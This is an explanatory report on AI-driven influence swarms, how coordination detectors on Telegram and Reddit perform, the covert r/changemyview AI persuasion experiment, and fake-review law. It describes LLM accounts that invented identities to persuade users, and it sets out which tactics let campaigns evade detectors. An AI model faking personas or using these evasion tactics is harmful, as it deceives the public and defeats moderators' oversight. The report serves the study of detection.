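They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older botnets copied and pasted text on rigid schedules, which created the repetition that detectors look for. Agents in a swarm can avoid this repetition because each can use suitable slang and post at different times.

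Real operations may only partly fit this definition. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) treats the fit as a matter of degree, since an operation can combine agents with human strategists, influencers and account managers. The Jerusalem Post describes a New York Times investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that used open-source AI to release thousands of autonomous bots. But researchers rarely know every member of a real campaign, so they can't calculate how many members a detector missed.

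Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, avoided this problem by creating the campaigns themselves.

### How the test worked

The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram, dated March to August 2025. The messages are in English and Russian and are mainly about the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. A Telegram channel is a feed that sends posts to subscribers, so each channel counts as an account here.

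They then added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B wrote the posts. Each invented channel imitated the writing style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about that day's headlines. It also published either one or four posts a day that pushed the campaign's story. Some stories concerned invented organisations, such as a relief group that diverted aid convoys. Others were vague rumours with no distinctive names.

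Some campaigns were better hidden than others. The channels could copy one text, paraphrase it, divide the work between English and Russian, or restate the claim in their own personas. They could post within five minutes of each other or over six hours, with or without a common link. The researchers tested 20 combinations and generated each three times.

Five detectors then looked for the campaign channels:

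- The copied-text detector looks for identical text within an hour.
- The shared-link detector looks for the same web address within an hour.
- The timing detector looks for channels that post in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity levels predict.
- The wording detector looks for posts within six hours of each other that share many words and two-word phrases.
- The semantic detector compares embeddings of posts within six hours of each other and counts a match when their cosine similarity is at least 0.85. Its embeddings cover both languages, so it can match a post with its translation.

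To compare two channels, A and B, the researchers counted their matching messages and adjusted for how much each channel posts:

pair score = matches ÷ √(posts by A × posts by B).

A channel's overall score is the sum of its five highest pair scores. Without the adjustment, large news channels ranked above the campaign, because channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts.

Suppose two news channels each publish 1,000 posts in two weeks, with 100 matches between them. Their pair score is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.10. Two campaign channels each publish 14 posts a day, or 196 in two weeks. If only their 56 campaign posts match, their score is 56 ÷ 196, or 0.29, so they rank higher despite having fewer matches. If each channel cuts back from four campaign posts a day to one, they have 14 matches among 154 posts, and their score falls to 0.09, just below the news channels' 0.10.

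### Results among real channels

The table gives the ROC-AUC for separating ten campaign channels from up to 195 real ones. The last column gives the share of the semantic detector's ten highest-ranked channels that belong to the campaign.

| Campaign | Copied text | Shared link | Timing | Wording | Semantic | Semantic, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
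| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same, with a common link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Personas, vague rumours, four posts a day | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrased, vague rumours, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
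| Personas, vague rumours, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Each of the first three detectors worked only when the campaign left the signal it detects. An operator can remove all three signals with little effort by having a model reword the posts, spacing them out and dropping the link. This supports the warning by Schroeder and colleagues, and the same weakness affects the kind of timing evidence that pointed to a common operator on Moltbook. The wording detector was harder to evade, but its score fell to 0.63 when a paraphrasing campaign had only five channels.

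The semantic detector found every campaign with four posts a day, including those in two languages. Varying the words is therefore not enough to hide a campaign that keeps repeating its message.

Posting less often hid the campaign much better. With personas and one campaign post a day, the semantic detector's top ten contained an average of 0.3 campaign channels, a total of one across the three versions of the campaign. The ROC-AUC was still 0.87 because campaign channels ranked above most real channels. But the real channels that most resembled each other ranked higher, and a moderator would look at those first.

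In one week of real data, the median channel had a semantic score of 0.14, and a tenth of channels scored above about 0.44. A campaign channel that matches five others at the rates in the pair-score example would score 1.43 with four campaign posts a day, far above nearly all real channels. With one campaign post a day, it would score 0.45, a level that about a tenth of real channels also reach.

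The perfect scores may also exaggerate how well the detector recognises coordination. The campaign channels' ordinary posts all came from one model reacting to the same day's headlines, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that this may have made the posts less varied than real ones. Some matches could therefore reflect the shared model and news sources. The researchers did not add unrelated AI-written channels that belonged to no campaign to the real data, so they could not measure this effect.

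### Which real channels the detectors flagged

The researchers also set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80% of the campaign channels, then counted the real channels it wrongly flagged. For busy campaigns, the semantic detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. For the quiet persona campaign, it wrongly flagged 16.6%, or about 32 of 195 real channels, while correctly flagging 8 campaign channels.

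The false alarms fell unevenly across political groups. The semantic detector flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% of channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of channels aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones.

The wording detector had a different bias. During the first two weeks of the June 2025 war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 56% of the open-source intelligence channels, but only 8% of the Palestinian and Arab channels. Although the Israeli group is small, the reversal suggests that the bias depends on the detector and the period, not on one group's way of writing. Channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat each other are most likely to be flagged.

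On Telegram, a channel drew suspicion because its neighbours published similar material, whereas the false matches that Wyss and Overdorf found between Reddit users followed demographic patterns. Some of the "false" alarms on Telegram may have been correct, since nobody knows which of the real channels were coordinating. State-aligned outlets that echo each other might, for example, take instructions from the same office.

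Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms run coordination detectors continuously, with public audits. They also want companies to disclose when they flag an account for coordination and to have a process for handling false positives. TeleTwin's results suggest that an audit should report errors separately for each community, because an overall rate of 16.6% would hide the difference between a group that loses almost a third of its channels and one that loses none.

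In practice, a moderator also can't choose a threshold that catches 80% of a campaign, because that requires knowing its members. Even at the 0.3% false-alarm rate for busy campaigns, a detector that found 80% of a forty-account operation on a platform with 100,000 accounts would flag 32 accounts correctly and about 300 wrongly.

### When a tight group is evidence

A moderator who finds a group of accounts that all resemble each other has only weak evidence that anyone is coordinating them. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested methods that look for such groups on 26 known influence operations. In almost every dataset, the methods found a group more tightly connected than chance would predict, whether or not the group was the operation.

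The researchers compared each pair of accounts with a null model, which describes how the accounts would behave if they acted independently. The comparison gives a p-value, the probability that independent accounts would act at least as close together as the pair did. Each pair's score is −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for unrelated pairs if the null model is right. The signal, μ, is the average score among the coordinated pairs.

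For k coordinated accounts among n, Iannucci and colleagues derived approximate limits. Fast methods can detect that a group exists when μ exceeds the smaller of

√n ÷ (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) ÷ (k(k − 1)).

No method is reliable, however much computing power it uses, when μ is below the smaller of

√(2 ln(n/k) ÷ (k − 1)) and √2 × n ÷ k².

With k = 40, as in the forty-account example, the limits are as follows.

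| Accounts searched | No method is reliable below | Fast methods work above |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the 26 real operations, the average signal was between 0.37 and 3.43, depending on the null model. That whole range is high enough for a list of 200 accounts but too low for fast methods to work among 100,000. A short list therefore helps as much when the signal is coordination as when it is writing style. Identifying the group's members is at least as hard as detecting that the group exists.

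The choice of null model matters because independent people also act at similar times. They wake at similar hours and react to the same news. A null model that allows for viral posts treats a burst of replies as normal, but it can also miss real coordination. One that ignores these reactions detects more operations but also wrongly flags more innocent groups.

Adding the scores from M independent and equally strong kinds of evidence lowers the limits by a factor of √M. The gain was smaller in the real operations because different members took part in different activities.

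These limits assume that the scores of unrelated pairs are independent once the null model has adjusted for normal behaviour. Accounts that use the same AI model to comment on the same news could break this assumption, and TeleTwin's simulated platform is an extreme example.

### A platform where one model writes almost everything

The researchers also built a simulation of the Telegram network, the "digital twin" in TeleTwin's name. It replays the real messages of 20 state-affiliated channels and replaces 100 other channels with AI agents, all running on Qwen2.5-72B. Each agent gets a real channel's description, eight of its posts as examples, and its usual posting rate. Every simulated hour, active agents read up to 12 recent messages and decide what to write or forward.

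The simulation reproduced some real behaviour. From June to August 2025, its daily number of posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But on the first day of the war, simulated posts about the conflict rose to only 2.2 times their previous level, while real ones rose to 10.6 times. A classifier could also distinguish the agents' posts from the real channels' posts with a ROC-AUC of 0.96.

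When the researchers added campaigns to this network, every detector failed. The semantic detector's ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 among real channels to 0.61 and 0.58 in two runs with a paraphrasing campaign with four posts a day. In all six runs with a campaign, catching 80% of the campaign channels meant wrongly flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

The main reason is that the ordinary agents already looked coordinated. Without any campaign, their median semantic score was 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 of the corresponding real channels. If agents post equally often, a score of 6.1 means that each of an agent's posts matches, on average, more than one post by each of its five closest neighbours.

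The campaigns were also more diluted than before, because each campaign channel now published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten. By the earlier calculation, its four campaign posts would add only about 0.4 to its score, slightly less than the quiet campaign's 0.45. Dilution alone might therefore have hidden much of the campaign even among real channels, so the drop from 1.00 to about 0.6 can't be attributed to the AI background alone. The researchers measured the 40-fold difference without any campaign, so dilution didn't affect it.

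The campaigns also influenced other agents. When some ordinary agents could read the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of the ordinary channels restated its claims in their own posts. None did so when the campaign was isolated. In the two paraphrasing runs, 11 of the 64 to 66 ordinary channels that the semantic detector wrongly flagged had repeated the campaign's claims. The same problem could arise with people, since someone who believes a campaign and repeats its argument starts to look like one of its sockpuppets.

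*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from a simulation in which 10 agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents. The campaign stood out because its posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with about 0.62 for the ordinary agents' posts. The ordinary agents had profiles based on real Twitter users, half on each political side, and the campaign agents were not told to hide. An AI-written background therefore doesn't always conceal a campaign, and it matters how varied that background is.

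In that experiment, the similarity was already 0.89 when the campaign agents had the same goal but didn't know who their teammates were. Agents run by unrelated supporters of the same candidate might look almost as similar if they were given similar instructions. The score would then reflect a common purpose or configuration, not a common operator.

### What happens as more honest users write with AI

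AI-written text is becoming more common on real platforms, although most still have far less of it than the simulation. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of sampled web pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, cite an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn. In their own sample of 995,629 posts, an author's more AI-assisted posts tended to get more reactions and comments, which gives honest users a reason to keep using AI.

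Honest users differ more than TeleTwin's agents do because they choose different models, give them different instructions and often supply their own ideas. But using several models may not restore all the variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models' answers to open-ended questions and found that the most similar answers often came from different models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still exceeded the earlier study's similarity threshold of 0.8. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. The risk of false matches is therefore probably highest where many people use AI to respond to the same thing, such as a news story or a planning application.

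Methods that start by detecting AI text would also weaken as AI-written posts become more common outside campaigns. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, placed messages written by GPT in real message streams, scored each message for signs of AI and combined the scores by user, time and topic. This recovered clear campaign patterns. A sudden concentration of AI-written posts on one topic is a useful clue if such posts are otherwise rare, but a much weaker one if many residents use a chatbot to draft their objections.

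TeleTwin doesn't show how much AI writing would make detection fail on a real platform. It compared a background of real channels with one in which a single model played every agent, and tested nothing in between. Its agents remembered only the last six hours, which probably made them react more alike. Stronger models may also play a wider range of characters than Qwen2.5-72B.

Low diversity is a common weakness of such simulations. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that, in those that measured variation in behaviour, AI agents usually varied less than people. This complicates the proposal by Schroeder and colleagues to test detectors on simulated swarms. A detector tuned on overly uniform simulations might wrongly seem useless, and one tuned on obvious simulated campaigns might seem better than it is. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues,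 2026) ran simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and also leaves claims about the real world to later validation.

TeleTwin's first test is more convincing because it adds known campaigns to real data, but its invented channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use older accounts. The campaigns also didn't change tactics in response to the detectors.

### Hotel reviews and planning comments

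In the forty-account example, suppose each of the twenty hotel reviewers writes 60 reviews, one of which praises the operator's hotel. If only those reviews match, and each pair of accounts posts them within the detector's time window, two accounts have a pair score of 1 ÷ 60, or about 0.017. Five such matches add up to about 0.08, less than the median of 0.14 among real Telegram channels. The comparison is rough because the review site differs from Telegram, but a semantic detector would probably miss these accounts.

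The twenty planning commenters would be easier to notice because most of their comments argue for the same outcome. However, real residents who want that outcome may also organise a campaign, share a template or repeat each other's arguments. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) distinguishes coordination from inauthenticity for this reason and notes that researchers have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic coordination.

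The detector would also have no basis for connecting the two groups, since hotel reviews and planning comments don't promote the same message. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that future detectors use account history, changes in an account's position in the network, and who influenced whom. These signals could help separate the planning commenters from the residents they persuaded, but TeleTwin didn't test them.

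## The covert Reddit experiment and the account labels platforms use

From November 2024 to March 2025, a covert experiment on Reddit used 34 accounts to post AI-written arguments in r/changemyview, a forum with nearly 4 million members where people invite others to dispute their opinions. The organisers handed over a full list of the accounts, which is rarely available for a real covert operation. Reddit had removed most of the accounts by the time the organisers came forward, but nobody appears to have noticed that the same people ran them.

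### How the experiment worked

The organisers introduced themselves as researchers from the University of Zurich and have never given their names publicly. They described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They wanted to measure how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. Members of r/changemyview award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind, which creates a public record of persuasion.

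The researchers' software handled each new post in four steps:

1. It checked that a model could answer the post without knowing about events after 2023.
2. It assigned the post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, a model saw only the post. In the personalised condition, the model also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas imitated the community's style.
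3. It generated 16 replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling prompt, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

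According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. The abstract, written before the experiment ended, covers 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped those that had since been deleted, which left 478. Replies won a delta 18% of the time in the personalised condition, 17% in the generic one and 9% in the community-style one, compared with 3% for human commenters.

The accounts could invent personal experiences, which gave them an advantage over honest commenters. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a prompt that forbade lying about facts but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". He therefore doubts that the experiment fairly compared models with people.

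The invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The forum's moderators listed these in their announcement, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that Reddit let the moderators release. In 43% of them, the account claimed a demographic, professional or personal identity.

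The researchers said they wrote none of the comments but checked each one for harmful content before it was posted. They evidently still approved false claims of having survived a rape. Because a person approved each comment, the accounts weren't AI agents in the strict sense. A disclosure rule that applied only to fully automatic accounts would not have covered this operation, even though a model wrote all of its arguments.

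### Whether anyone linked the accounts

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The researchers' list of accounts included some that Reddit had already removed. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, report that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though they note some confusion about the order of events. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure.

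Reddit probably removed the 21 suspicious accounts one at a time, without discovering that one operator ran them. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company learned of the experiment only after it was over, and neither Reddit, the moderators nor the researchers have described anyone connecting the accounts before March. If Reddit had connected the 21, it could have searched for others with the same technical traces, yet 13 accounts were still active when the moderators published their list. Those 13 may have left different traces, however.

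The researchers also report that no user raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments, but some may have reported their suspicions privately or kept them to themselves. In their announcement, the moderators reassured members that discussing the fake accounts would not violate the forum's Rule 3, which suggests that members normally avoided such accusations in public.

A coordination detector would have had little evidence to use. The released comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so at most 17 threads contain more than one of them. The accounts therefore almost never appeared together, unlike the four Moltbook accounts that commented on the same posts within seconds of each other. The Reddit accounts also promoted no common message, because each comment disputed whatever opinion a member had just posted. Two accounts could easily have argued opposite sides of the same issue.

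Writing style might have been more useful. The 33 accounts in the released data posted an average of 46 comments each, and the median comment has 226 words, which gives roughly 10,000 words per account. That is about twice what researchers in the 2010s wanted for linking accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the accounts argued in a recognisable way. The accounts disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93% of comments and cited outside sources such as laws or studies in 75%. In earlier studies of human counter-arguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority.

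But Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the accounts with one another, or with human comments from the same threads. A moderator might use their figures to separate these accounts from people, but not from another operator's accounts. A fair test of linkage would add AI-written comments by unrelated operators who used the same models for the same purpose. The release also doesn't record which model wrote each comment, so nobody can use it to tell whether similar comments share an operator or only a model.

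### Who was responsible

The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the University of Zurich and asked it to prevent publication. They wrote that the forum is "a decidedly human space" and that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

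After the complaint, the committee told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that it would review such projects more strictly. It also defended the value of the results and called the risks minimal. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned all the accounts, and Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

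It remained unclear who the operator was, even with a confession and a list of accounts. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards, so the researchers were responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, said she would first have to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. An operator-level link can show that the same party controls several accounts without showing whether that party is an employee or an employer.

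### Reddit's labels and human checks

Reddit began planning human verification within weeks of the scandal and announced its current rules on 25 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the announcement's headline was "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". According to TechSpot, the competing discussion site Digg had shut down its app a few weeks before the announcement because it could not control bots.

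Reddit now puts an "App" label on accounts that use automation in permitted ways. Developers get the label by registering their accounts. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) explains that labels previously appeared on an app's posts, and that since 31 March they have also appeared on its profile. Readers can see from the label that they are dealing with software, but they may not be able to see who runs it, since press coverage of the scheme mentions no duty to name the operator. X has a similar tag for "good bots", and on Moltbook an owner's claim post links an agent to an account on X.

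Reddit checks unlabelled accounts for signs of automation, such as how quickly they write, and may ask suspicious ones to prove that a person is behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* lists Face ID and passkeys as ways to do this, both of which confirm on the user's own device that its owner is present. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that these requests would be rare and that Reddit wants to know whether there is a person, not who it is. As of November, Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) still criticised the company for checking only accounts it already suspects.

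These checks add to Reddit's ordinary spam removal. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts per day, often before anyone sees their posts, according to Business Standard's *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human*. This figure doesn't measure how many accounts Reddit misses.

Reddit's new verification rules would probably not have stopped the r/changemyview experiment. One researcher could have passed the check for every account, because Face ID confirms that a phone's owner is present but doesn't check whether the owner has other accounts or wrote the post. Reddit also doesn't prohibit members from writing with AI, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). r/changemyview itself bans undisclosed AI text, but a check for human presence can't enforce that ban.

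The check does make a fully automatic operation harder to run, since someone has to be available whenever Reddit asks. In the forty-account example, one person might be briefly interrupted forty times. To catch sockpuppets, a platform would have to limit how many accounts the same person can verify. It could do this without learning anyone's name if an outside service issued each person a fixed number of anonymous credentials. The limit should be higher than one, because many people have good reasons for a second account, such as asking about an illness. Even a limit of three would force the operator of forty accounts to recruit at least thirteen other people. Reddit is considering outside services, including World ID, but its stated goal is only to confirm that a person exists.

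Registration, like Moltbook's claim posts, could reveal that bots wrote the planning comments without revealing that one operator ran the bots. A label that linked to the operator's main account would show the connection if the platform had verified that account.

### How readers react to labels

Labels can only help readers who notice them. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an online experiment in Germany in which participants rated a short text about nutrition. A note that AI had written the text made no meaningful difference to the ratings, but only about 42% of the participants shown the note remembered that the text had mentioned a source at all.

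The result is therefore compatible with an effect on the readers who noticed the label. If a label affects only the 42% who notice it, the average change across all readers will be less than half the change among those who notice. A more prominent label might have had a larger effect, or it might have had none because people don't care who writes nutrition advice.

Other research suggests that noticing wouldn't be enough. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) cites a 2025 paper by Gallegos and colleagues titled *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a paper by Palmer and Spirling. According to its title, people dislike AI authors even though the models argue convincingly. A reader may dislike the source of an argument and still accept the argument, so both can be true.

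These findings are a reason not to expect labels to neutralise persuasion, but they may not apply to r/changemyview. The soundness of nutrition advice doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas a comment that begins "as a Black man" relies on readers trusting a life story, which an AI label directly contradicts. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure duties alone can't deal with systems that simulate credibility, and they call for independent audits of how such systems argue. But a visible label would, on its own, remove much of the deception in invented biographies. It would do less about the outside sources, which appeared in more comments than personal experience did.

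Openly declared bots may also get a worse reception. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube account whose profile said it was an AI agent that fact-checks videos. YouTube removed many of its first comments, and the developers suspected that the spam filter had reacted either to the links or to the admission that the account was a bot. More comments survived once they left out the links and waited several hours between posts, so the admission probably wasn't the main problem. Some viewers seemed put off by the admission, though. One replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and left the conversation. This is only one account's experience, but an operator who expects such reactions has a reason not to disclose that an account is a bot.

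Once readers get used to seeing bots labelled, they may also take a missing label as a sign that a person is writing. The German experiment and the findings in these titles don't show how large this effect is. If it is large, labels that only honest operators use would make sockpuppets more convincing. Platforms could test this by showing users feeds with different shares of labelled accounts and asking how much they trust the unlabelled ones.

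### Why require a label that dishonest operators won't use

Self-declared labels cost little and require no stylometry or proof of identity. They let a platform leave useful bots alone and concentrate on unlabelled accounts that behave like software. They also give well-meaning operators a clear instruction, which matters when many people are running an agent for the first time.

The obvious objection is that an operator who wants to deceive people won't declare anything. Even the r/changemyview researchers, who weren't criminals and knew the rule, didn't disclose their use of AI. They said disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". An astroturfer, who fakes grassroots support for a client, could give the same reason.

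The best reply is that a duty to declare makes silence an offence. Without that duty, an accuser has to show that the posts were false or did harm, which is hard to settle. The moderators and the university never agreed about the harm, but they didn't have to argue about whether the accounts had broken the rules, because the researchers admitted it. The moderators didn't need to examine the arguments in the comments to say that every comment by these accounts violated the forum's rules. A statute such as California's bot disclosure law can similarly attach legal penalties to silence.

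How well this deters operators depends on what they stand to lose. Suppose hiding the automation is worth g to an operator, who faces a penalty L with probability p. Hiding then pays whenever

g > p × L.

In the r/changemyview experiment, Reddit removed 21 of 34 accounts, or 62%, without a confession. If operators faced the same odds of a penalty, the penalty would have to be only about 1.6 times the gain to make hiding unprofitable. But the researchers lost only an account each time, and accounts are easy to replace. Novaknown points out that a brand can buy an old account, and estimates that the upvotes needed to make a planted post prominent enough for chatbots to quote cost about 40 cents.

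Better detection alone would therefore change little, since even an operator whose account was certain to be removed would only have to replace it. A fine or a ban on the operator could be a much heavier penalty, but the enforcer would first have to identify the operator. The operator of the r/changemyview accounts came forward voluntarily.

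## Fake-review bans in the United States and Britain

Operators who post fake reviews risk heavy fines in the United States and Britain, as well as the loss of their accounts. But reading a single review is a poor way to tell whether it is fake.

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked 288 UK adults to judge whether AI had written each of 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half the reviews came from Amazon, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other half, with instructions to vary the length and include slang and typing errors. Participants classified 50.8% of the reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 35.8% of the AI-written reviews and wrongly flagged 34.2% of the Amazon ones as AI-written. At these rates, if AI had written one in ten reviews on a site, only about 10.4% of the reviews readers flagged would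 be AI-written.

The higher a review's star rating, the more often participants called it fake, whoever had written it. A fake complaint about a rival hotel might therefore be more convincing than fake praise.

Seven language models from early 2025 did no better than people, with accuracy between 36% and 50%. On average they identified only 9% of the AI-written reviews, and Grok-3 classified every review as real. Newer systems such as Gemini 4 Carbon identify nearly all long texts that are fully AI-generated. But the Amazon reviews averaged only 36 words, which gives a detector far less evidence, so Carbon could be much less accurate on them.

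Under US and British law, whether a review is fake depends on whether the experience it describes was real. Meng and colleagues instead counted a review as fake if AI had written it. Even a perfect AI detector wouldn't settle the legal question, because it would miss hotel stays invented without AI and flag reviews by real guests who used AI to describe theirs.

### The American rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has had a rule on reviews and testimonials since October 2024. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) includes the full text. The ban on fake reviews covers material misrepresentations about any of three things:

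- whether the reviewer exists;
- whether the reviewer used the product or service, or otherwise had experience with it;
- what that experience was.

The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the FTC's rule on consumer reviews has no requirements specific to AI but applies to AI-generated reviews. An earlier draft would have banned any review by someone who "does not exist". *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (FTC, 2024) explains that the agency narrowed this wording to avoid banning virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters that advertise products.

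The third item concerns what happened, not the reviewer's opinion. According to FTC staff guidance, this ban doesn't cover reviewers who merely claim to like a product they dislike.

The FTC's ban applies to businesses, including individuals who sell products or services, and to brokers who sell fake reviews. Ordinary consumers aren't liable for the reviews they write. The FTC gives the example of a business that employs one real consumer to write fifty reviews under different names, which is very close to running sockpuppets.

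A business that writes or sells fake reviews breaks the FTC's rule whether or not it knows that they are fake. A business that buys fake reviews of what it sells, or obtains them from its staff or their close relatives, breaks the rule only if it knew or should have known that they were fake. It has no general duty to investigate, but ignoring clear warning signs can make it liable. The FTC's examples of these signs include reviews that appear too soon after a purchase, an unusual number of reviews in a short period, and emails showing that an employee is posting from several accounts.

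Fines require stronger evidence of knowledge. The FTC must show that the business actually knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that objective circumstances imply that it knew. The maximum fine is $53,088 per violation, which Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) still listed in October. Courts decide how to count violations and can impose much smaller fines.

Sites that only host reviews are exempt, even if they ask customers to submit them and calculate average ratings. They don't have to screen reviews or contact reviewers. During the consultation, some people proposed requiring proof of purchase or identity checks. The FTC declined because it wanted the rule to target those responsible for clearly deceptive conduct, though it added that platforms still have significant responsibility for fighting fake reviews.

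The rule also counts an evaluation as a review only if it appears on a site, or part of a site, dedicated to such evaluations. A recommendation in an ordinary Reddit thread doesn't qualify, though it may count as a testimonial if an advertiser paid for it.

### The British ban

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It defines a fake review as one that purports to be based on a person's genuine experience but isn't. Businesses may not submit or commission such reviews, sell services that help others do so, or conceal that a reviewer received an incentive. The Act treats these practices as unfair in all circumstances, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that a review influenced anyone's purchase.

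Unlike the American rule, the British ban also places a duty on sites. A business that publishes reviews, or ratings based on them, must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones out and remove any that appear. Under guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the ban, a site should:

1. publish a clear policy against fake reviews and hidden incentives;
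2. regularly assess the risk that they will appear;
3. look for suspicious reviews and investigate them;
4. remove fake reviews and penalise those responsible;
5. check whether these measures work.

The Act doesn't require sites to verify purchases, so a site can rely on other checks if they are adequate for its size and risks. The CMA can decide without going to court that a business has broken the law, and then fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

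The CMA (2026) confirmed in a statement on Muse, a personal AI agent from Meta, that the usual consumer-protection rules apply to AI agents. A hotel is therefore unlikely to escape the ban by arguing that its agent, not an employee, posted the reviews.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of its rule in only one case, against the company Growth Cave, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Among other things, the FTC alleged that people who gave testimonials hadn't disclosed that they worked for the company. That month, it also sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. The letter template's example of a violation is a company that pays employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family.

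On 11 May 2026, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner over fake reviews, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*. LexBlog's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) says the complaint accuses the company of creating and buying fake reviews and obtaining them from employees and relatives. The complaint seeks civil penalties.

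Other recent FTC cases have involved reviews as one issue among several. Newsroom America reports that the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million over allegations that included suppressing negative reviews, breaking shipping promises and making misleading statements about supply chains. The sum therefore doesn't show what review violations alone might cost.

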